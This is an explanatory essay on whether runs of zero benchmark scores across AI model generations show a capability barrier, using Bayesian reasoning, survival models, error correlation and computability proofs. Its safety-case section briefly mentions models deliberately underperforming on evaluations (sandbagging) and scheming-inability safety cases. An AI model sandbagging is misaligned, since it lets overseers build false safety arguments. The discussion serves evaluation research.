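# Repeated zero scores across AI model generations as evidence of a capability barrier

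## What a run of zero scores is, and what a barrier would be

On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a new kind of OpenAI model, o3-preview, scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

Flat stretches like the one before December 2024 are common in AI testing. A *run of zeros* is a series of scores at or near zero on the same test by several successive model generations. A *model generation* is a new leading model, or family of models, that replaces the previous one. A run of zeros may mean that something blocks the capability, or that models are improving steadily but have not yet had their first success. These explanations lead to different predictions about the next model, but the scores alone often fit both.

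The ARC example includes two kinds of model. GPT-3 and GPT-4o are *base language models*, which OpenAI trained to predict text and which answer without extended reasoning. o3-preview is a *reasoning model*, which OpenAI trained to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers.

### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for marking answers. ARC-AGI-1, for example, has 800 items. Each shows around three pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* explains. An evaluator puts each item into a prompt, sends it to the model, collects one or more attempts and marks them. The evaluator can compare a short answer with the correct one, run the model's code against a set of checks, or have a second model judge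 the answer. The score is the share of items the model got right. When the evaluator allows several attempts, the usual figure is *pass@N*, the share of items solved at least once in N attempts.

The *harness*, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use during the test. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company hosting the model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some hosts returned errors or cut answers off early, and in that comparison an error counted as a wrong answer. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes scores, but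 not every evaluator will.

So a zero shows only that this model, in this harness and with this many attempts, produced nothing that the marking rule accepted. It doesn't show how close the failures came, since an answer with one slip in the last line scores the same as gibberish. The number of attempts can matter even when every model scores zero. On ZeroBench, a set of 100 hard questions about images, 20 models had one attempt at each question, and all scored 0%. With five attempts and some randomness in the sampling, most of the models tested answered between one and three questions correctly at least once, and the best answered seven. No model answered any question correctly all five times.

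Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence for inferring capability, never a direct measurement of it, and that the inference depends on assumptions about how the two connect. For a zero, the main assumption concerns *elicitation*, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts or extra training. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats it as common ground that tests can only set a lower bound on capability. One success proves that the model can do the task, but after a failure it remains possible that a better prompt would have worked, so a claim that the model cannot do the task is only as strong as the elicitation effort behind it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmark scores can overstate real-world ability as easily as they understate it, though a score of zero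 cannot overstate it.

### Four explanations of a run of zeros

A *barrier* keeps success out of reach however far present trends continue. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, explained the early ARC scores this way. It said that GPT-type models retrieve and apply procedures learned in training but cannot combine them into new ones, so no amount of extra computing power would have brought GPT-4 to o3's score. That may be right, but a climb from 0% to 5% is also consistent with the early part of a rising curve.

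That second possibility is the *floor effect*, in which a test is so hard that models of different ability all score zero and improvement does not show. A standard formula from educational testing, which Jo and Wilson discuss under the name item response theory, shows how this can happen. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the item. Suppose that a test has 100 items of equal difficulty, and that four model generations improve by equal steps, closing the gap b − θ from 10 to 7 to 4 to 1. The expected number of correct answers is then 0.005, 0.09, 1.8 and 27. The first two generations would most likely score zero, the third would get a few items right, and the fourth would score far higher, although the rate of progress never changed. The formula never lets the chance of success be exactly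 zero, so it assumes that there is no absolute barrier, which is the point in dispute. It shows that steady improvement can produce a run of zeros, but not whether it did in a given case.

ZeroBench is a real example. Its designers broke the 100 questions into 334 easier subquestions, such as the price of one item on a menu when the full question asks for the total. The same 20 models that all scored zero on the main questions scored between about 3% and 24% on the subquestions. The models differed in ability, but the main questions were too hard to show it. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates the same loss of sensitivity at the top of the scale. In its toy model, a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics test locates a system on a general capability index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4. Sensitivity also falls near zero,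 because the curve relating scores to capability flattens at both ends.

Zeros can also come from a faulty test or weak elicitation, and then they reveal little about the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. In one, the hidden checks call a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Even a success on such an item is suspect. OpenAI questioned GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible, and in one of them the model's chain of thought drew on remembered release notes for the software. Weak elicitation can produce a zero even on a sound test, for example when the harness withholds a needed tool or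 a limit on answer length stops the model halfway.

The last explanation is that the test's makers may have picked the items because current models failed them. For the 2,500-question academic exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors tried each draft question on several leading models. Only questions that the models got wrong (or, for multiple choice, answered worse than chance on average) went on to human reviewers. Out of more than 70,000 logged attempts, some 13,000 questions reached that stage. Models still scored above zero on the finished exam, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and the reasoning model o1 at 8.0%, partly because models answer inconsistently and sometimes get right a question they previously got wrong. Phan and colleagues call the low scores partly a product of design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. *ZeroBench*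 describes a test filtered until the leading models of the day scored exactly 0%, and reports that a year later the best result with five attempts was 19%.

The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, so it measures how strongly a record of scores supports one explanation over the other. If the makers of a test removed every item that a model could solve, that model was certain to score zero whether or not a barrier exists. The Bayes factor is then 1, and the zero is not evidence for or against a barrier. Later models were not used in the filtering, so their zeros do carry some information, though less than it seems if they closely resemble the models that were used.

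More than one explanation can also apply to the same run of zeros. ZeroBench had both a floor effect and a guaranteed first zero, and it reports that some of its questions probably still contain errors.

### Three scopes of barrier

Suppose that a barrier really is there. It still matters what it is a barrier to.

Some barriers hold for any system. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of travellers must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models fail at the larger sizes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then pointed out that with a three-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. Every system will therefore always score zero on six pairs, and including that size is a fault if the test is meant to measure reasoning. In reply, *The Illusion of Thinking*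 limits its analysis to fewer than six pairs and notes that most models already collapse at three, where a solution takes only 11 moves. The impossibility proof doesn't explain those failures.

A *method-bound barrier* holds for one way of building or running models and disappears when the method changes. If ARC Prize is right about the GPT models, they faced this kind of barrier. It cannot have applied to every system, because simple programs that searched possible transformations by brute force had scored up to 50% on the puzzles years earlier.

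Other barriers hold only for a particular budget of compute or attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines what a model can solve relative to a computing budget. A task is out of reach if the model's chance of success is vanishingly small, feasible if the chance is above some reliability threshold, and in between if the model succeeds occasionally. If a model solves a task on average once in a million independent tries, a hundred attempts give it about a one in ten thousand chance of any success, while three million give it about a 95% chance. A success is useful only if there is an easy way to recognise it. A budget-dependent barrier can be overcome by spending more or by getting more attempts for the same money.

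"Models cannot do this" can express any of these claims, so people who agree on the scores may disagree about scope without noticing. Said of the ARC puzzles in 2023, it was false of computer programs in general but a fair description of the GPT models of the day. As a forecast about language models with a different training method, it would have held for about a year. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this definition, an evaluator who has not got the model to "try" has learned nothing about what it can do, which is why elicitation matters so much. The definition does not settle how many tries the model gets, with which tools, or at what price, so a claim about a barrier has to state those separately.

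### Why the question matters in practice

Developers of AI systems use failed tests as evidence of safety. The usual vehicle is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. An *inability argument* is a case that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare it to trusting that an infant will not steal a diamond, and set out its general form:

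1. A red team, people who think as attackers would, lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restrained them.
2. The team designs *proxy tasks*, safer stand-ins such that a system which fails them could not carry out the real plan either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training to do them, for instance on human demonstrations.
4. That extra training reliably brings out what the system can do.
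5. The system stays incapable for as long as it is deployed, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the real attackers, or the system itself, would be.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this form of argument to cyberattacks. Its example of a harm is a model that helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are hacking exercises in which the solver hunts for a string of characters hidden in a target system. The evidence is results showing that the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The paper also lists what could defeat the argument, including most of the four explanations under other names. Evaluators may have tried too little to draw out the model's abilities. The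 model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Commercial pressure may also lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model happens to fail, which is a motivated form of item selection.

A safety argument about the current model doesn't need a capability barrier. A floor effect doesn't weaken the argument either, provided that the proxy task is no harder than the harmful task it stands for, because a model just below the required level lacks the capability just as one far below it does. The argument fails if the tests are faulty or the elicitation is weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken, warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

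For the next model, the relevant quantity is the *hazard*, the chance that it will be the first to succeed, given that all earlier ones have failed. A zero caused by a floor effect is compatible with a high hazard, as the step from 1.8 to 27 correct answers suggests. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task, much as ZeroBench tests easier subquestions about images. Nobody in this literature expects inability to last. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability, and that systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds if capabilities keep accelerating. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts the same for manipulation.

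When testing is less frequent than development, an argument based on one model's results also has to cover the models developed before the next test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that, in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers object that developers are working to add some of the abilities in question, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because they make products more useful. They want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

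## What probability theory says about repeated failure

Bayes' rule relates a run of zeros to the probability of a barrier. Its odds form, which Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys derived in 1921 according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), is:

odds of a barrier after the zeros = odds of a barrier before the zeros × Bayes factor

A barrier that rules out success makes the zeros certain, so the Bayes factor in favor of a barrier is 1/q, where q is the probability of the same zeros without one. If q is 0.9, the Bayes factor is 1.1, and the zeros are almost no evidence of a barrier. If q is 0.01, the Bayes factor is 100, which raises a 50% probability of a barrier to 99%.

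Since q cannot exceed 1, a zero is never evidence against a barrier. A genuine success refutes a barrier of the same scope, however many zeros came before it. Choosing q is hard because the probability of the zeros without a barrier depends on how models would improve, which might be quickly, slowly or in jumps.

### A constant chance of success

The simplest assumption is that, without a barrier, every generation has the same chance of the first success. If that chance is 20% and the prior probability of a barrier is 50%, the first generation has a 10% chance of success. Without a barrier, five zeros in a row have probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The Bayes factor in favor of a barrier is therefore about 3, which raises the probability of a barrier from 50% to about 75%. The sixth generation's chance of success is then about 5%, the 25% probability of no barrier multiplied by 20%. After ten zeros,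 the probability of a barrier is 90% and the next generation's chance of success is 2%.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 20% chance. If each generation had a 50% chance of scoring above zero without a barrier, five zeros would raise the probability of a barrier to 97%. If each had a 2% chance, that probability would reach only 53%. The results also depend on the prior. With the original 20% assumption, someone who began at 10% instead of 50% would reach 25% after five zeros.

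### The hope function

In the constant-chance case, each failure makes the next attempt look less likely to succeed, but this is not true of every search. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) poses a problem about a lost letter. The letter is in a desk with probability 0.8, equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers, and somewhere else with probability 0.2. A searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds them empty.

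One can picture the letter as equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them drawers and two outside the desk. Seven empty drawers rule out seven places, leaving one drawer and the two places outside. The chance that the letter is in the desk has therefore fallen from 0.8 to 1/3, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.1 to 1/3.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
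|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

In general, suppose a desk has n drawers and the prior probability that the letter is in the desk is L. After i drawers turn out to be empty, the probability that the letter is in the desk is (n − i)L/(n − iL), and the probability that it is in the next drawer is L/(n − iL). As i grows, the first probability falls and the second rises.

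Falk and colleagues also describe an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one again. Her search behaves like the constant-chance model. After seven failures, the probability that the letter is in her desk is 0.61, because she has probably missed some drawers. The probability that her next try succeeds is 0.076, down from 0.1. Both probabilities fall more slowly than the probability that the letter is in the desk does in the orderly search.

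AI progress resembles the orderly search when each failure eliminates one of a finite number of possibilities. Suppose that developers think a capability will appear within the next eight tenfold increases in training compute, if more compute can produce it at all, and have no reason to favour one increase over another. Each failed increase then makes success on the next more likely, but also makes it less likely that more compute is enough. Progress resembles the professor's search when successive models repeat much the same attempt, so that their failures rule nothing out. The desk also has a last drawer, whereas few people can say with confidence which model generation would be the last one worth trying.

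Falk and colleagues also suggest a variation in which the searcher may overlook a letter that is there. If the searcher misses the letter half the time when opening the right drawer, then after searching seven drawers without finding it, the probability that it is still in the desk is 0.69 instead of 0.33. In AI testing, overlooking the letter corresponds to weak elicitation, so failures in careless tests only slightly reduce the belief that success is possible.

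People find this reasoning difficult. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, about the desk or about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. Thirty-five students saw that the overall chance falls and 27 saw that the chance for the next step rises, but only 12 saw both. No student who had to give numbers got all three right in a problem. In two thirds of the answers, students held a probability constant. Some kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, and several of them compared the search to a lottery or coin tosses, where past results carry no information. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10%.

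Another student solved both problems by treating the outside 20% as two extra places. This gave Falk and colleagues the idea for a version with ten drawers, two of them locked. In a new group of 54 students, 18 solved it, but none of them then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure.

The two common mistakes have counterparts in arguments about AI. One is to hold the overall chance constant, which treats the failures so far as no evidence about whether the capability is reachable. The other is to hold the chance per step constant, which ignores the possibilities that the failures have ruled out.

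### Steady progress

The searcher doesn't improve in either search, but AI models do. The earlier example of a floor effect used a test of 100 equally hard items on which models improve steadily. The log-odds of solving an item (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) start at −12 for the first generation and rise by 1 with each generation. The first generation then has about a 6 in a million chance on each item, and the tenth about a 5% chance. The calculation below again assumes a 50% prior probability of a barrier.

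| Zeros so far | Probability of those zeros without a barrier | Bayes factor | Probability of a barrier | Chance that the next generation scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 54% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 74% | 21% |
| 9 | 0.06 | 18 | 95% | 5% |

Six straight zeros are almost no evidence of a barrier, because none of the six generations was likely to solve anything even without one. The sixth had an expected score of only 0.09 items. The ninth has an expected score of 1.8 items, so its zero is surprising and accounts for most of the final Bayes factor. The hazard in the last column rises at first, as it does for the next drawer in the desk, because each generation is better than the one before. It falls once continued zeros make a barrier the better explanation.

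An observer who has only the zeros cannot know that the models started at −12. Models that started at −20 would only have reached −12 by the ninth generation, so nine zeros would be close to certain. If the two starting points are equally likely, the average probability of nine zeros without a barrier is 0.53, and the Bayes factor drops from 18 to 1.9. Zeros are informative only when there is other evidence that the models would probably have succeeded by then without a barrier. That evidence has to come from tasks where scores change, such as the easier subquestions of ZeroBench or a related test whose difficulty relative to the first is known.

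The calculation also assumes that the items are equally hard and that success on one is independent of success on another. If ten of the 100 items were three steps easier than the rest, the probability of six zeros without a barrier would be 0.66 instead of 0.87, so fewer zeros would be needed as evidence of a barrier. More would be needed if success on the items were dependent. For example, if every item required the same missing skill, so that a model solved all 100 or none, the test would provide only as much evidence as a single item, and the probability of nine zeros without a barrier would be 0.97.

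### What no successes say about a rate

Medical researchers face a similar problem when no patient has yet had a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The rule follows from the exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives by finding the rate that would produce no complications in n patients only 5% of the time. For n = 100, solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of 2.95%.

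A model that fails 100 independent attempts at a problem probably succeeds less than about 3% of the time. If it instead fails one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen items, the same limit applies to its average success rate over items of that kind. Either way, the limit applies only to that model under the same prompt and harness, not to the next model. Repeated sampling, which evaluators have used on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, can lower the limit for one model a great deal, but it adds no data from other generations. If five generations all fail and are treated as five trials with a common success rate, the upper limit is 45%, which excludes very little.

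The rule also doesn't account for inadequate detection. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a treatment had no adverse effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Weak elicitation is the equivalent failure of detection in an AI test.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the rate itself can distort later calculations. Someone who treated the 3% limit as the model's success rate would expect 30 successes in its next 1,000 attempts, even though the first 100 had produced none. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting all available information into the prior, partly because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions.

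The best-known estimate from a neutral prior is Laplace's *rule of succession*. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, that the trials are independent once that chance is fixed, and that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Five failures give 1/7, or 14%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral prior that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, gives 1/12, or 8%.

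Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to the failure to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. With 64 years of failure counted from 1956, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on what counts as a trial. The ten-year figure becomes 99% if each trial is a month and 83% if each is two years. Model generations raise the same problem, because a company that divides the same progress into eight releases instead of four doubles the number of trials without producing more evidence.

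Davidson's alternative uses background knowledge to set the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v), where v controls how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. With N = 100 and v = 1, it takes 100 failures to halve the chance to 1/200. With v = 10, an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the same 100 failures reduce it only to 1/110. A low forecast in this framework comes mostly from an initial expectation that the task is hard. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence that it would take much longer.

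He acknowledged that assuming a constant chance is unrealistic, and examined models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In these models, the chance of success on the next trial starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, much like the last column of the steady-progress table. After a few decades, the two kinds of model gave results within a factor of 2 of each other, because the sequential models included no information about how many steps remained. The agreement is less useful when there is evidence about the remaining steps, such as partial scores.

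More importantly, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the claim that every future trial will fail, so the probability of a barrier stays at zero however long the run of failures becomes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes the biologist's alternative, which gives such a generalization a positive probability. Wrinch and Jeffreys had already taken the essential step of assigning a general law its own share of the prior. If half the prior goes to a barrier and the other half is uniform over possible success rates, five failures raise the probability of a barrier to 6/7, or 86%, and leave the next generation a 2% chance of success.

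That 86% is higher than the 75% from the constant-chance example because a uniform prior makes early success likely, so failure is more surprising. The same five zeros give a Bayes factor of 6 with the uniform prior, 3 with a constant 20% chance, and 1.05 under steady progress from −12.

### Survival models with a "cured" fraction

Statisticians use a *mixture cure model* for an event that may never happen. The model assumes that a share π of patients is immune to the event and that the rest eventually have it. The proportion still free of the event at time t is π + (1 − π)S(t), where S(t) is the proportion among those who are not immune. In the constant-chance example, the probability that k generations all fail has the same form, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ, and a barrier corresponds to immunity.

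A medical study usually follows many patients, some of whom relapse. If the curve showing the share of patients still well then levels off, the height of the plateau gives an estimate of the share who are cured. One test with a run of zeros is like one patient who is still well. To estimate the share of tests on which AI will never succeed, a researcher would have to follow many tests and record when each had its first success. Studies of the rates at which runs of failure end can do this.

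A plateau can mislead even with many cases. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients, none of them immune, whose hazard rose and fell, coming close to zero at regular intervals. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, near one of the low points, the curves appeared to level off with 55 to 60% of patients still free of the event. Standard tests indicated a plateau and sufficient follow-up, and the fitted models gave estimated cured shares of 56% and 54%. With follow-up extended to between 6 and 7, the curves showed a new plateau at about 25%, which also passed the tests.

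Their simulation is deliberately artificial, but AI progress could plausibly come in waves as well. If success on some task depends on a change of training method, the hazard will be near zero between changes and high just after one. A record of zero scores that ends during a quiet period would look like a barrier. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* sensibly assumes that follow-up is insufficient unless the data show otherwise, but no test can detect what happens after the last observation.

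Putter and Andersen's main objection is that cure models ignore what else can happen to a patient. Among 1,406 people who received bone marrow transplants for a form of leukaemia, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. In a cure model, patients over 30 appeared somewhat more likely to be cured of relapse, but they were actually more likely to die of something else first. Similarly, if evaluators stop running a benchmark after several zeros, or its makers replace it, its record ends without a success. Counting that record as a permanent failure would inflate the estimated share of tests with a capability barrier.

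More data would not distinguish a permanent barrier from a declining chance of success. As *survextrap* points out, the same survival curve arises if a fraction of the population is immune, or if everyone faces the same hazard and it declines towards zero. In the constant-chance example, the overall hazard is 10% for the first generation, 8.9% for the second and 4.9% for the sixth. Those figures fit a 50% prior on a permanent barrier, but they fit equally well if there is no fixed barrier and success becomes less likely with each generation, perhaps because developers lose interest in the task. Only evidence about the cause of the failures could separate the two explanations.

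### Why similar models are not independent trials

The constant-chance calculation multiplied 0.8 by itself five times, which is valid only if the generations' results are independent. Successive models often share training data, architecture and methods, so one model's failure makes the next one's failure more likely even without a barrier.

A formula from survey statistics measures how much precision is lost when results are correlated. If k results have an average pairwise correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent results. Ten models whose results have a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent results. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the number of equivalent independent results approaches a limit of 1/ρ, here 1.25.

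*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted the other in 1,000 pairs, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

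Other measurements show at least as much overlap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between pairs of models. A few questions with enormous answers inflate that figure, and more robust methods give 0.64 to 0.67. Together with Kohli's result, these correlations imply that ten models would count as about 1.2 to 2.2 independent ones.

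In the same set of numerical estimates, the deviations of one model's repeated answers from its own average on a question were almost uncorrelated. The rule of three requires this when used to bound one model's success rate on one problem. But repeated answers are a poor substitute for new problems or new models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, over a whole set of items, ten ratings of each item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

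Failures by different companies' models are less independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *OpenGameEval* (2026) found stronger family effects on programming tasks in a game engine. Differences between four model families accounted for about three quarters of the variation in ability among 13 models, so *OpenGameEval* does not treat the 13 as independent.

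The effective number is still only a rough guide to a run of zeros, because it describes the precision of an average, whereas a run of zeros depends on the chance that all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine that chance for three or more models. For example, suppose three models each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. If the number of failures is always odd, with every odd combination equally likely, each pair is still independent, but all three fail together one time in four. If the number of failures is always even, all three never fail together.

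Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Any problems with wrong answer keys would add to the excess, since no model can get them right.

Researchers disagree about what the overlap means. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they added question difficulty to their statistical model, much of the apparent correlation on two large leaderboards disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative. Kohli had also adjusted for difficulty, but it explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. The results differ largely because Kohli measured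 difficulty by disagreement among people, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from which questions the models failed. If a question is easy for people but every model fails it, Kohli's method treats the failures as shared error, whereas Jo and colleagues' method attributes them to difficulty.

Jo and colleagues recognise the problem with their measure. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation nearly disappeared, because any weakness those models shared looked like a property of the questions. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports that, among 12 models on a test of common sense, the weaker ones failed largely the same items. This pattern makes it difficult to tell whether those items were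 simply hard or the models shared a blind spot.

The second model's failure was largely predictable from the first's, whether the cause was ordinary difficulty or a shared blind spot, so the two failures count as fewer than two independent trials. The cause matters more for forecasting, because growing ability should overcome ordinary difficulty, while a shared blind spot may last until developers change the method. Estimating the correlation between models' results requires other tests, on which at least some models succeed, because correlation is undefined when every result is zero.

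In the original example, correlation between models can reduce the probability of a barrier after five zeros from 75% to 59%. The example assumes a 50% prior on a barrier that holds for any method, and a 20% chance that each generation scores above zero if there is no barrier. If there is a 0.8 probability that a single draw decides the result for every model built to the same recipe, and each model otherwise has its own draw, the correlation between models is 0.8. Five zeros then have probability 0.71 without a barrier, so the Bayes factor is 1.4 instead of 3.

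A sixth model built to the same recipe as the first five has less than a 1% chance of success, compared with 5% when the models were independent. It will probably fail whether the barrier applies to every method or only to this one. A new recipe may avoid whatever blocked the old one, so a model built to it has about an 8% chance. The assumptions already gave an 82% chance that something blocked the old recipe, and the five zeros raise it to 96%. The zeros are much weaker evidence about whether a different recipe would work.

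## Mathematical proofs of what a model cannot compute

A proof can establish a capability barrier without any record of failures. If a theorem shows that no system of a certain kind can do a task, repeated zero scores from such systems add no further evidence of the barrier. But the theorem applies only to systems that meet its definition, and that definition is often narrower than people assume.

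### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

Such a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

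- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b ≤ t.

The two middle conditions imply that a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so more data or longer training cannot help. On a test that requires all four answers to be right, every generation of these perceptrons would score zero, even though each could get three of the four right.

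Minsky and Papert's general result concerned parity, which is whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. (Exclusive-or is parity for two inputs.) Their perceptrons could have a first stage of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the inputs. They proved that such a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to all n inputs.

A layer of trainable units between the inputs and the output removes the barrier for exclusive-or. One unit outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs is above 0.5, meaning that at least one input is 1. A second unit outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5, meaning that both inputs are 1. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the difference is above 0.5.

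Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could compute more, but suspected that studying them would be unproductive. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train such networks, and used exclusive-or as one of their examples. The 1969 theorem is still true, but the barrier it described was specific to one method. Minsky and Papert's pessimism about layered networks was a guess that the theorem did not prove.

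### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers to produce one new token. In each layer, every position in the text receives information from its own and earlier positions in the layer below. In a model with L layers, information can therefore go through at most L successive steps. A longer text adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so the maximum number of successive steps stays the same.

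Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits made of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and each gate can take any number of inputs. Despite the fixed depth, TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication and parity, because majority gates make it possible to count.

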